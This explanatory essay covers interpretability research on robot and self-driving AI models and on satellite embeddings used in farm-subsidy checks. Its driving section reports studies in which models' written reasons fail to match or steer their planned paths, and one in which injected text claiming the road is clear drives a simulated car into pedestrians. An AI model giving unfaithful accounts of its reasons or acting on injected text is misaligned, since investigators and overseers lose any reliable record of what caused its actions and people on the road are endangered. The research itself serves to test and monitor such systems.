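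One might suspect that the instruction gets lost on the way, but it doesn't. In the late layers of every model that takes instructions, a probe could tell with over 99% accuracy which kind of prompt the model had received, such as the correct one, an empty one or one that named the wrong object. Yet π0.5 carried out a task in 29 of 30 attempts after an instruction *not* to do it. Changing the name of the object made no statistically significant difference to where the arm ended up. The information was present and the arm's behaviour hardly depended on it, which is exactly the gap that probing leaves open. (The 99% is also less impressive than it sounds. Telling an empty prompt from a full one doesn't require any grasp of what the full one means.)

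Language does matter when the scene alone doesn't show which task to do. With an empty prompt, π0.5 succeeded in 31.6% of attempts on tasks where the objects largely make the goal clear, but in only 5.8% where the same scene allowed several goals. With the correct prompt, it succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on both.

Grant and colleagues then used a drastic form of activation patching. They recorded the numbers in the last two layers of the component that generates movement while π0.5 performed one task, then copied them in, moment by moment, while it faced a different scene with a different task. In 99.6% of 1,968 attempts, the arm's movements followed the old task. When the team copied in random numbers of the same size instead, the movements followed the old task no more often than chance. On a real arm, patching triggered the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts for one pair of tasks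 and in 18 of 26 with the roles reversed. When the team moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the hand still closed at the old position in all 50 attempts, sometimes grasping nothing.

The researchers conclude that these models store movements tied to fixed coordinates. The transplant alone is weak support for this. Only the output step comes after those two layers, so copying their contents at every moment is close to replaying recorded commands, which would make any robot miss an object that had moved. Without the transplant, the real arm did reach for the object in its new place. Failures that occur without the transplant are better evidence. On a benchmark that moves objects, π0.5's success rate falls from 92–98% to 8–38%.

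Grant and colleagues found something much more like a concept in an earlier part of π0.5 that processes images and language. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and added a single direction to the internal numbers at the filler's positions. The arm then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 6 for a random direction of the same size and 139 for the real instruction. So this direction represents a particular goal, and the later layers use it. Related edits worked on three of the other four models. The team computed the direction from runs with the real instruction in the same scene, so the edit restored a goal the model could already carry out rather than creating a new one.

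To find out which words matter, Wulff and Cangelosi took 10,000 moments from recorded robot tasks and altered the instruction in five ways, from swapping in a synonym to deleting the whole instruction. They estimated that reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", had the largest effect in the early layers of both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. In GR00T N1.7, naming an object that wasn't in the scene had almost the same effect as using a synonym, which is unexpected if the model looks for the object it has to pick up.

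These results don't prove that either model understands "left". Wulff and Cangelosi compared every predicted movement with the original demonstration, so a reversed instruction counts as having an effect whether the arm would go the other way or just move badly. For π0.5, the estimated effect of reversing directions also had the opposite sign from the effect measured by exact patching. The results are compatible with those of Grant and colleagues, because a word can alter the predicted movement without determining whether the task succeeds.

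In GR00T N1.7, reversing directions had this large effect but barely changed the overall pattern of the internal numbers. Small internal differences can therefore matter a great deal, which is a problem for rankings based on how much a layer changes, such as Panda and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison for Alpamayo 1.

Other researchers have steered robots using features with fairly plain meanings. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found directions for speed and direction of movement and used them to change the behaviour of two models, in simulation and on a real robot arm. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, applied sparse autoencoders to the same kind of model. Some of the features they found correspond to basic movements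 and some to meanings, and steering these features changes what the robot does. Other features respond to individual episodes from the training data. They found that training on a small dataset produces more of this memorisation, while larger datasets favour general features. This might help explain why an arm trained on a few demonstrations fails when someone moves the basket.

### Do the features match human concepts?

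Researchers have found representations of cars ahead, road markings, speeds and goals in networks that nobody had told to use human concepts. These results count against the idea that all machine representations are alien. They don't refute Humphreys's narrower worry that some of a network's representations may match no concept that people have or could acquire.

Engineers feed the route and the speed into the planner as named numbers, so finding them again inside the network reveals little about what it learned on its own. Features for cars and road markings are better evidence, because the network had to derive them from pixels. Researchers also tend to present the features they could name. Motzkus and Bernhard say that giving every feature a clear meaning is generally not feasible, and neither driving study reports what share of the features a person could name or how much of the driving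 those features account for. Without those two figures, it's hard to say whether people can interpret most of the network or only the easy parts.

Some of what researchers can't read may also be in what the autoencoder fails to copy. When Grant and colleagues ran π0.5 through autoencoders that handled each movement token separately, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 81.3%. When they averaged the tokens first, it fell to 3.3%, even though the copy preserved more than 95% of the variation. The missing few percent can therefore contain nearly everything the arm needs, and a list of clearly named features that omits it would not be enough to run the robot.

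Even a good name doesn't tell people what a feature does. Someone who knew only the name "car ahead" would not guess that the feature affects the traffic-light score. Features that no everyday word fits can still help engineers look for the cause of a failure. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), for example, sorts a robot model's features by whether they accompany a certain type of failure or a clean success.

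The size of these networks seems to be at least as big an obstacle to understanding them as their strangeness. Grant and colleagues suppressed single features linked to 79 concepts. Depending on the model, this made no difference in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tried, apparently because the models encode the same thing many times over. To explain one movement, a researcher may have to follow dozens of features that each contribute a little. Removing them one at a time can miss the effect of every one, just as removing a red light wouldn't reveal its effect on a car that would stop anyway for the stopped car in front.

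### From open models to the cars on the road

All of these experiments need access to the network's internal numbers, so outsiders run them on open research models. The planner of Gagvani and colleagues is particularly easy to study because its query gives researchers one short list of numbers to examine. Alpamayo 2 Super has no equivalent list, because its trajectory component reads stored numbers for every token. GTRS scored only 0.746 for staying on the drivable area with the autoencoder inserted, so its features may not be the ones that a competent driver depends on.

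The robot results give a more direct reason for caution, since findings often fail to carry over even from one open model to another. The transplant that controlled π0.5 in 99.6% of attempts controlled GR00T N1.5 in 57.0% and the smaller SmolVLA in 52.1%. Averaging tokens before the autoencoder ruins π0.5's performance, but on X-VLA it works better than keeping them separate (80% success compared with 51%). Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues argue in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* that insights from language models also don't simply transfer to robots. Given how much results vary between robot models, findings from a one-camera planner are unlikely to carry over to a robotaxi.

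The methods should carry over better than the findings. A manufacturer has the weights, the logs and the computing power, and Motzkus works at a car-parts supplier, AUMOVIO, so the industry has people who know how to use these methods. Some of the tests also take very little work. To repeat the rear-camera test, an engineer only has to blank the picture and see whether the planned path changes.

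## When a car states its reasons, did those reasons steer it?

Vision-language-action models such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo write an action and a reason for it before they output a trajectory, for example "slow down because a cyclist is moving into the lane". If the stated reason was what made the car slow down, an investigator or an injured cyclist could learn a lot from a text log, without the special tools and access to weights needed to read the network's internal numbers.

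Sometimes what a car says it will do doesn't match the trajectory it plans. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) shows five frames from a simulated drive by the model MindDrive. In every frame, MindDrive wrote that it would maintain a slow or moderate speed but planned to accelerate. The car hit a pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last frame. Cases where the two match are harder to judge, because the words may still have had no influence on the trajectory.

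### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, point out that written reasoning can improve a car's driving without faithfully reporting what produced the car's actions.

Written reasoning can improve a car's driving without steering it, if the text helps the model learn during training. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be most valuable as a training aid, with a model learning from explicit reasoning and later driving with shortened text or none. The better driving scores that NVIDIA reported after adding written reasoning to Alpamayo are therefore evidence only that the reasoning is useful, not that it steers the car.

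The car's stated reasons sound right partly because of the texts used in training. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, older datasets often described a scene without linking it to what the car did, or cited events the model could not yet have seen. NVIDIA designed its texts to avoid both problems, but the reasons in them are still the likely motives of the human driver in the recording. A network that copies such texts learns to write the reason a person might have given, but copying alone doesn't make the network's trajectory depend on that reason.

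On 200 driving samples, Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The later version often produced a better trajectory even when its text was no better or had got worse, though its sideways accuracy improved most reliably where its text had improved. The study shows that driving can improve without better stated reasons, but 200 samples split into several categories give only a rough idea of how often this happens.

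### What a causal test requires

Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness by what happens when someone overwrites the text. They picture an ideal model as a chain:

scene → description → justification → decision → trajectory

Each step depends only on the step before it. If a researcher replaces the decision "keep lane" with "turn right", the car should plan a right turn, whatever the cameras show. For the last step, this means

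P(trajectory | scene, decision overwritten with *d*) = P(trajectory | *d*)

Requiring the stated reason alone to determine the trajectory is too strict for any real car. "Turn right" doesn't give the position of the kerb, so the planner has to use the scene as well. Alpamayo's trajectory component reads the image tokens directly, so it would fail this requirement. A more workable test is to change the stated reason and check whether the trajectory changes to match.

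Consistency is much easier to check. A chain is consistent if the description fits the scene, the decision follows from the justification, and the trajectory carries out the decision. Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful chain must be consistent, assuming a perfect judge of consistency, but a consistent chain may not be faithful. One part of a network could detect a cyclist and brake while another part detects the same cyclist and writes "brake for the cyclist". The text would always match the braking, but deleting it wouldn't affect how the car brakes.

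### Rewriting the reason

Manalu and colleagues ran this kind of causal test in October 2026 on four models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo 1 and its successor Alpamayo 1.5. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, a public dataset of city driving, and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's own dataset. They left the images alone and edited the model's own text in one of five ways:

- They deleted it.
- They replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length.
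- They swapped in a decision from another scene.
- They negated the decision with a fixed template.
- They had a language model rewrite it as a different decision, such as "nudge right" instead of "nudge left".

A network may react to any change of wording, even a harmless one. The team therefore also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

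effect of an edit = shift in path after the edit − shift in path after the paraphrase

Each shift is the average displacement from the path that the model produced with its original text and the same random seed. For a sense of scale, the team also measured the shift from blanking all the cameras. All figures are in metres:

| Model and number of scenes | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Negated | Rewritten | Cameras blank |
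|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, 799 | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.196 | 2.37 |
| ORION, 799 | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | 0.107 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, 349 | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.037 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo 1, 349 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.101 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, 349 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.600 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision moved the path 0.639 metres further than the paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 metres, so the extra movement from rewriting the decision was about 19% as large (0.639 ÷ 3.28).

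Removing the text from AutoVLA and ORION affected them much more than changing its meaning did. Telling ORION to do something different affected it slightly less than a harmless paraphrase did. Both models seem to depend on having some text in the right place, but very little on what it says.

Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Changing the meaning of the text had a clear effect, but deleting the text had almost none. Presumably the trajectory component can usually get the same information from the images, but a false sentence makes it deviate from what the images show. If so, the original sentence often makes little difference to the trajectory, even though a different sentence would have changed it.

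Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled. Whether 19% is weak depends on what the edit changed. Blanking the cameras removes the car's view of the road, while a nudge within a lane moves the car by perhaps a metre. If the edit changed "nudge left" to "nudge right", a shift of 0.639 metres could be most of the change required. If it changed "stop" to "keep speed", the shift was tiny. A car at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, or about 14 metres if it brakes firmly to a stop. The two paths should therefore end about 50 metres apart. On average, the rewritten decisions moved the endpoint only 2.09 metres further than the paraphrases did. The published averages combine both types of edit and give the size of the shift but not its direction.

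The team also tested the link between the text and the images by erasing an object that the model had named as its reason and letting the model write a new reason. They checked 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo 1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The new texts stopped citing the erased object, which is good evidence that the models don't simply invent their reasons. But the new path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't say how often this happened.

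### Left, right and bends in the road

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether unedited text at least describes where the car goes. For every scene in which the model's text described a move to the left or right, they checked whether the path ended to the left or right of the car's starting direction.

| Model and dataset | Went the stated way | Share | Median gap between "left" and "right" paths |
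|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo models did no better than a coin toss. This looks damning, but the test has a problem with bends, for which Manalu and colleagues describe no correction. On a curved road, the endpoint moves sideways even if the car stays exactly in its lane:

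sideways shift ≈ distance² ÷ (2 × radius of the bend)

Over 64 metres, a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres shifts the endpoint by about 4.1 metres, far more than a nudge does. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives a real example. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left to avoid a trash bin, and its path ended 6.58 metres to the right, which the endpoint test would count as a contradiction. But the lane itself curved right, and the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the middle of the lane to 0.54 metres left of it, as the model had written.

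Bends in the road probably don't explain the whole result. If they go left and right about equally often, they should pull the score towards 50%, but real nudges of a metre should still leave the "left" and "right" paths roughly two metres apart at the median, and the observed gap was one centimetre. With 155 scenes, chance could explain some of the difference. The nudges may also have been very small, or the car may have returned to the middle of its lane before the path ended. Measuring the largest sideways move relative to the lane would help distinguish these cases from nudges that never happened.

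Yu and colleagues did take the lane into account when they had people compare text and path in 100 cases where Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason was sound. In 26 cases, the path failed to carry out the stated manoeuvre. That 26% covers all manoeuvres, including keeping the lane, so it isn't a corrected version of the 46%, but it suggests that Alpamayo 1.5's path matches its text much more often than the endpoint test implies.

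AutoVLA's 93% is also weak evidence that its text steers the car. When Manalu and colleagues changed the decision in the text, the paths barely changed, so the text can't be what usually makes the car go the stated way. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as an input, and if the instruction says which way to turn, both the text and the path could be following it.

### When the text does steer the car

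The strongest evidence that written reasons can steer a car comes from *VLADriveBench*, a paper by Uber's self-driving research group (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The team put Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty simulated road and kept replacing its text with a warning about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, the car had travelled 20.1 metres less than it did with the model's own text. Re-inserting the model's own text in the same way left every predicted path unchanged, so the insertion itself didn't cause the difference.

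They then put obstacles on the simulated road. When the model generated its own text, it stopped every time. They also tested it with inserted text saying that the road was clear and it should accelerate. With this text, the car drove into a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and into a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

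These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real footage, so the simulator's images are unfamiliar to it, which probably makes it rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues treat the measured effects as upper bounds.

ORION's text and path agreed more often than Alpamayo's did, but the reason stated in the text hardly affected the path. One of ORION's own braking texts shortened its planned path by 0.437 metres on average. The same text with its words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.429 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres.

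Alpamayo 1.5's text influenced its driving even in some situations where the two rarely matched. As it approached a stopped car, it braked early and was soon crawling, while its text was still an instruction to slow down. In that stretch, text and action matched only 13% of the time. A low rate of agreement therefore doesn't rule out influence, and a high rate doesn't prove it, since ORION had a high rate even though its text did not influence its driving.

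In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict this. Alpamayo 1.5's path didn't change at all when they gave it reasons for incompatible behaviours, but they tested this in only one scene. This result fits with the others if the text matters mainly when the images leave some doubt about what to do.

Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models causal questions, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, while the general-purpose model it was built on scored 70.6%. Part of the drop may come from answers in the wrong format, which counted as errors. Across the models, scores on these questions barely correlated with the accuracy of the paths (−0.1), though a moderate correlation could easily go undetected with so few models. A model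 can evidently plan fairly good paths while answering causal questions badly, so a fluent answer after a crash would be poor evidence of what caused the car's action.

A text that strongly influences how a car drives can also mislead the car. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. If the car ignores the text, errors in the text can't affect its driving, but the text is useless as an explanation.

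### Rewarding consistency

One remedy is to train the model to keep its text and its driving in line. Foutter and colleagues built a second model, called Pinocchio, that estimates whether each of five links holds:

- scene and description
- description and justification
- justification and decision
- decision and path
- justification and path

They then used reinforcement learning to train a driving model with the reward

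reward = −(average displacement from the human path) + sum of log(probability that each link is consistent)

Another term covers the correct format. Because of the logarithm, one broken link lowers the sum sharply. If Pinocchio gives all five links a probability of 0.95, the sum of their logarithms is about −0.26. If one of them falls to 0.1, the sum is about −2.51, which penalises the model as much as another 2.25 metres of displacement.

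They tested the result on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States:

| What the training rewarded | All five links consistent | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Accurate paths only | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Accurate paths and the five links | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Foutter and colleagues report an improvement of 4 percentage points over the best earlier method and 18 points over training for accurate paths. The path error was about 4% higher than with training for accuracy alone. Google's Gemini model judged the consistency and also labelled the examples that Pinocchio learned from, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce what Gemini rates as consistent. Gemini's labels did match the majority label from four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases.

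The team also tested the model on rare dangers, using Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The newly trained model recognised the hazard and responded appropriately in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. A difference that small could easily be luck.

None of this shows that the text gained more control over the path, because Foutter and colleagues didn't overwrite the trained model's reasons to see whether the path changed. Results from the Alpamayo models hint that it might have. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1.5 with rewards for matching its text, and Nguyen and colleagues found that text moved its path three to five times as much as it moved Alpamayo 1's. But they note that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the rewards may not be the cause.

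### Checking each plan against its reason

Another option is to compare the text with the path while the car is driving and raise an alarm if they don't match. Yu and colleagues tried this on 150 text-path pairs from Alpamayo 1.5. They chose the pairs for variety, so the rates may differ from those in ordinary driving.

Checking a reason makes sense only if the reason is sound, and 50 of the 150 reasons weren't. In 43 of those 50, the text relied on something the images didn't support, such as a car "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. Of the 75 texts about keeping the lane, 61 were sound, but only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes were.

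For the 100 sound texts, the team asked language models to judge whether the path carried out the stated manoeuvre. When given only the raw positions and speeds, the models often mistook bends for sideways moves. Adding the car's position relative to its lane raised their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82. The best judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching pairs.

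Mismatches were a useful warning sign. Human annotators rated the path as unsafe in 7 of the 26 mismatched pairs (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 matching pairs (3%). Checking for mismatches can't catch those two, because a dangerous plan can match its text. Most mismatches were harmless, so braking hard at every one would create new dangers.

Speed is a further obstacle, because Alpamayo makes a new plan ten times a second. One of the judges, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, typically took 3.75 seconds per plan, during which a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 56 metres. A model called Jev 1.14, which outputs probabilities instead of text, took 0.1 seconds but raised false alarms on 22 of the 74 matching pairs. The team didn't time Opus 5.5. Waiting for two alarms in a row raised the precision of a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.58 to 0.88, but reduced the share of mismatches it caught from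 88% to 60%. The test also relied on people to pick out the sound reasons beforehand, which nobody can do in a moving car.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes a way to intervene in a robot's reasoning before the robot moves. While the robot's model is still writing, a small added component predicts whether the finished reasoning will be correct, and the method steers the text. This can help only if the movement depends on the part of the text that changes. The paper summarises an earlier experiment in which researchers corrupted the reasoning of a robot model called DeepThinkVLA. The robot's actions were sensitive to which object the text named, but not to spatial terms or the order of the steps. Correcting the object's name might therefore help such a robot, but correcting "left" to "right" probably wouldn't.

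### Binding the planner to its decision

Zhang and colleagues went further in November 2026 by redesigning the planner so that it has to work from the stated decision. Their model, Commit2Drive, commits to one of four speed decisions (stop, slow, keep or accelerate) and a target, such as a final speed of 6 metres per second. The planner receives this commitment as a code that contains no other information from the language model.

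A fixed rule also assigns a decision to any planned path. If the car's final speed is below 0.5 metres per second, the decision is "stop". Otherwise, a speed change of more than 1 metre per second counts as "slow" or "accelerate", and anything less counts as "keep". For example, a plan that goes from 8 to 6 metres per second counts as "slow". The team can then count how often a plan contradicts the stated decision.

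A planner could still ignore the code, because in ordinary recordings the scene alone is enough to predict what the driver did. The team therefore trained the planner on several versions of each scene, with the same route at different speeds, so that only the code indicated which version to plan. Without these extra versions, 25% of plans contradicted the decision, compared with 2% when they were included.

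| | MindDrive | Commit2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Plan contradicts the stated decision | 83.5% | 1.8% |
| Plan follows a decision that researchers force on it | 27–30% | at least 99% |
| Actual motion contradicts the stated decision | 69.6% | 52.4% |
| Driving score (maximum 100) | 73.24 | 78.50 |

The most important result is the causal test. When researchers forced a different decision, the plan nearly always changed to match. The better driving score shows that making the plan follow the decision doesn't have to make the driving worse, although MindDrive's developers reported 78.04 for their own model, which would make the two models' scores about equal.

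The car's stated decisions match its actual motion much less closely than they match its plans. The car keeps making new plans, so over the next three seconds it may do something different from what it had just committed to. Someone who read "slow" and watched the car would see it do something else more than half the time. In SimLingo, a different model, the gap between decision and motion was only 21.0%, even though its plans contradicted its decisions 49.3% of the time. A close match between the decision and a single plan evidently doesn't guarantee that the decision describes what the car goes on to do.

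Commit2Drive also covers only speed. The team tested it only in a simulator, and the 1.8% figure comes from ten routes. The planner has learned to follow its commitments, but nothing forces it to do so in a new situation. The code contains the decision but not the reason for it. If the model slows the car and its explanation mentions a cyclist, the test shows that the decision to slow down shaped the plan, but not that the cyclist led to the decision.

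Zhang and colleagues have one way to close that gap. The planner accepts a commitment from any source, so they let two hand-written rules make some of the decisions, one for red lights and one for imminent collisions. The driving score on the ten routes changed little, from 53.09 to 51.57. When the red-light rule makes the car stop, a log entry naming that rule records the real reason for the decision, though the rule still relies on a neural network to detect the light.

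## How do satellite and aerial images become decisions about land and homes?

Farmers whose subsidies depend on satellite images and homeowners whose insurers photograph roofs from the air may never encounter the machines that interpret those images, whereas passengers in a self-driving car know that a machine is driving them. These subsidy and insurance decisions start with remote sensing, the measurement of things from a distance by the light, laser pulses or radio waves they reflect or emit.

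### From a meadow to a number

Suppose a subsidy requires a farmer to mow a meadow by a certain date. Healthy leaves absorb most red light and reflect much of the near-infrared light, which lies just beyond what people can see. The normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI) measures this contrast:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

The score is calculated from surface reflectances, the shares of incoming light that the ground reflects, and a farmer can check it with a calculator. An unmown meadow with reflectances of 0.45 and 0.05 scores (0.45 − 0.05) ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.80. After mowing, the reflectances are 0.30 and 0.12, and the score falls to (0.30 − 0.12) ÷ (0.30 + 0.12) = 0.43.

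Software has to estimate the reflectances from what the satellite measured, and each step can introduce an error. The table shows what some errors, with sizes chosen for illustration, would do to the score of the unmown meadow:

| Error | Near-infrared | Red | NDVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Near-infrared calibration 5% too low | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Some haze left in the image | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
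| Storage offset not subtracted | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Thin cloud missed | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The satellite's detector produces a count for each patch of ground in each band (range of colour). Software converts the count to radiance, the amount of light arriving from that direction:

radiance = gain × (count − dark count)

The dark count is what the detector registers without light. Detectors age, so an outdated gain gives the wrong radiance. NDVI is fairly robust to such errors, because an error of the same percentage in both bands cancels out.

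Radiance also depends on the sunlight at the time, so the software divides that out:

reflectance = π × radiance × *d*² ÷ (*E* × cos θ)

Here *E* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, *d* is the distance to the sun relative to its average, and θ is the sun's angle from the vertical. If *E* is 1,000, *d* is 1 and cos θ is 0.8, a radiance of 115 gives a reflectance of about 0.45. The formula assumes flat ground that scatters light equally in all directions, so a slope facing the sun will look too bright.

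The result still includes the effect of the air, which scatters and absorbs light on its way down and back up. El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues (2026) mapped Moroccan farmland in *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings*, partly with images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites that a program called Sen2Cor had corrected for the atmosphere. Such a correction relies on an estimate of the haze. If the estimate is too low over one valley, the leftover haze adds more to the red value than to the near-infrared, and the vegetation there looks less green than it is.

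Even the file format can cause errors. Sentinel-2 files store reflectance multiplied by 10,000, as a whole number. Since January 2022 the European Space Agency has also added 1,000 to each number, so a program that only divides by 10,000 gets reflectances that are 0.10 too high.

Next, the software has to exclude clouds. El Moussaoui and colleagues kept only images in which clouds covered less than 30% of the pixels. That limit applies to the whole image, so an image can pass even if cloud completely hides a meadow. Software can also mask individual cloudy pixels, but this can miss thin cloud. In the table, the unmown meadow scores 0.50 under thin cloud, close to the 0.43 of a mown one.

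Combining images over time reduces the influence of a single bad one. Sentinel-2 passes over the equator every five days, which gives about six images a month, though clouds make some unusable. El Moussaoui and colleagues used the median value for each month. But a median can hide a real change. If a month's clear images score 0.80, 0.80, 0.78, 0.43 and 0.55, the grass was probably cut and started to regrow, but the median is still 0.78.

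A classifier then assigns the meadow to a category. It might use a simple rule, such as "mown if NDVI falls by more than 0.3", although drought or heavy grazing could cause the same fall. Other classifiers learn from labelled fields. The best one in the Moroccan study used a time series of satellite measurements and classified land cover with 93% accuracy. In the resulting maps, overall accuracy was nearly the same for all three types of input (85–86%), but the share of land mapped as trees ranged from 14.57% to 29.79%. If a payment depended on whether a parcel was an orchard, the choice of input could determine whether the payment was made, and the overall accuracy wouldn't show which map was right about that parcel.

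Finally, an agency compares the category with what the farmer declared. With NDVI, the farmer can dispute the result at any step, for instance by showing that a cloud covered the meadow when the image was taken.

### Sixty-four numbers without names

This becomes much harder when a neural network replaces the reflectances and indices with an embedding. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Google DeepMind model that summarises a year of optical, radar and other observations of each 10-metre square of land in 64 numbers. Training pushes these numbers to contain enough information to reproduce the year's measurements, but it doesn't assign a meaning to any of them. Their squares always add up to 1, so one number can't grow in magnitude without others shrinking.

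Embeddings are popular because they work well with few labelled examples and save users most of the processing described above. Brown and colleagues report that, across 15 mapping tests, their embeddings produced errors about 24% lower on average than the next-best method. But if a classifier based on embeddings labels a meadow "not mown", the farmer has no values like 0.80 and 0.43 to recalculate.

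Several studies have tried to find out what the numbers stand for. El Moussaoui and colleagues found that one of them, A49, tracks NDVI with a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.73. This fairly strong link still leaves about half of the variation in rank unexplained, so A49 can't replace NDVI in a dispute. None of the 64 numbers had a fixed physical meaning, and the embeddings were a poor guide to when in the year vegetation peaked.

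Together, the numbers in an embedding contain much more information than any one of them does alone. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier work in which the full embedding explained more than 90% of the variation in 14 of 26 environmental variables, and close to 97% for temperature and elevation. The temperature result is less surprising because AlphaEarth's data include climate simulations.

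A few of the 64 numbers are often enough to identify a single type of land cover. Garcés-Gómez (2026), in *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?*, reached 98% of the baseline accuracy with between 2 and 12 of them, depending on the type. van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis (2026), in *NeurEO*, found a response that distinguishes the northern edges of woodland from the southern ones. Few people would have thought to look for that distinction, but it is easy to understand once found.

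The most thorough test is *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface* (Young and Keshav, 2026). It applied sparse autoencoders, which researchers have also used on driving networks, to AlphaEarth and to Tessera, a similar model that Young and Keshav helped develop. Tessera describes each square with 128 numbers. On farmland in Iowa, one of those numbers separated crops well, but its low and high values corresponded to different land cover. Corn made up 93% of the squares with the lowest 2% of values, while developed land made up 68% of those with the highest 2%. A feature from the autoencoder was easier to interpret. Corn made up 91% of the squares where it was active, compared with 45% of the whole area.

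Young and Keshav then looked for features that became active after a known event, such as a fire or a landslide, and not before. They chose the features on one set of events and tested them on others. Using these features, they dated 85% of the new disturbances to the expected period. In the hardest case, Australian fires, the figure was 62%, compared with 37% for random features. They also removed the 32 fire features from the embeddings of a burned area in California, and a probe trained to find the burn became 19 percentage points less accurate. Removing 32 random features made almost no difference. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that those features contained most of the information the probe used.

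The features still omit information that matters in a legal decision. They reflect how badly a forest was damaged but don't show whether storms, bark beetles or logging caused the damage, since all three remove the canopy abruptly. A landowner accused of illegal felling could have lost the trees in a storm, and the embedding would look much the same either way. Young and Keshav also couldn't recover when during a year a forest was cleared, so an annual embedding seems a poor way to check a mowing deadline.

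What the embeddings reveal depends on the model. Small fires in the southeastern United States, where the undergrowth recovers quickly, stood out in Tessera but hardly at all in AlphaEarth. AlphaEarth separated corn from soy more clearly than Tessera did. A mown meadow also regrows within weeks, so AlphaEarth might miss mowing too, though the researchers didn't test this. They recommend checking that a product captures the relevant phenomenon before using it to enforce a rule. Outsiders can check both models because the method needs only the published embeddings and a reliable map of past events.

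### Farm subsidies

Satellite images affect the income of farmers who receive subsidies across the European Union. The European Court of Auditors' *Anti-fraud measures in the CAP* (Common Agricultural Policy) explains that direct payments to farmers generally depend on how much agricultural land they have. Governments therefore need to check what farmers declare, and each member state runs an Area Monitoring System to do this. According to the Irish Farmers Journal, Ireland's system interprets Sentinel images of about 1.3 million declared parcels and gives each one a green, yellow or red result, with red causing trouble for the farmer.

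EU law requires member states to assess the quality of their systems every year, but figures for how often a red result is wrong are hard to find. Even a low error rate could affect many farmers. Suppose 2% of Ireland's parcels break a rule, and the system flags 90% of those but also 3% of the parcels that comply. The calculation would be:

correct red results = 1,300,000 × 0.02 × 0.90 = 23,400

wrong red results = 1,300,000 × 0.98 × 0.03 = 38,220

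About 62% of the red results would then be wrong, even though the system would classify nearly 97% of all parcels correctly. These rates are invented, but they show why a red result should start an inquiry rather than settle it.

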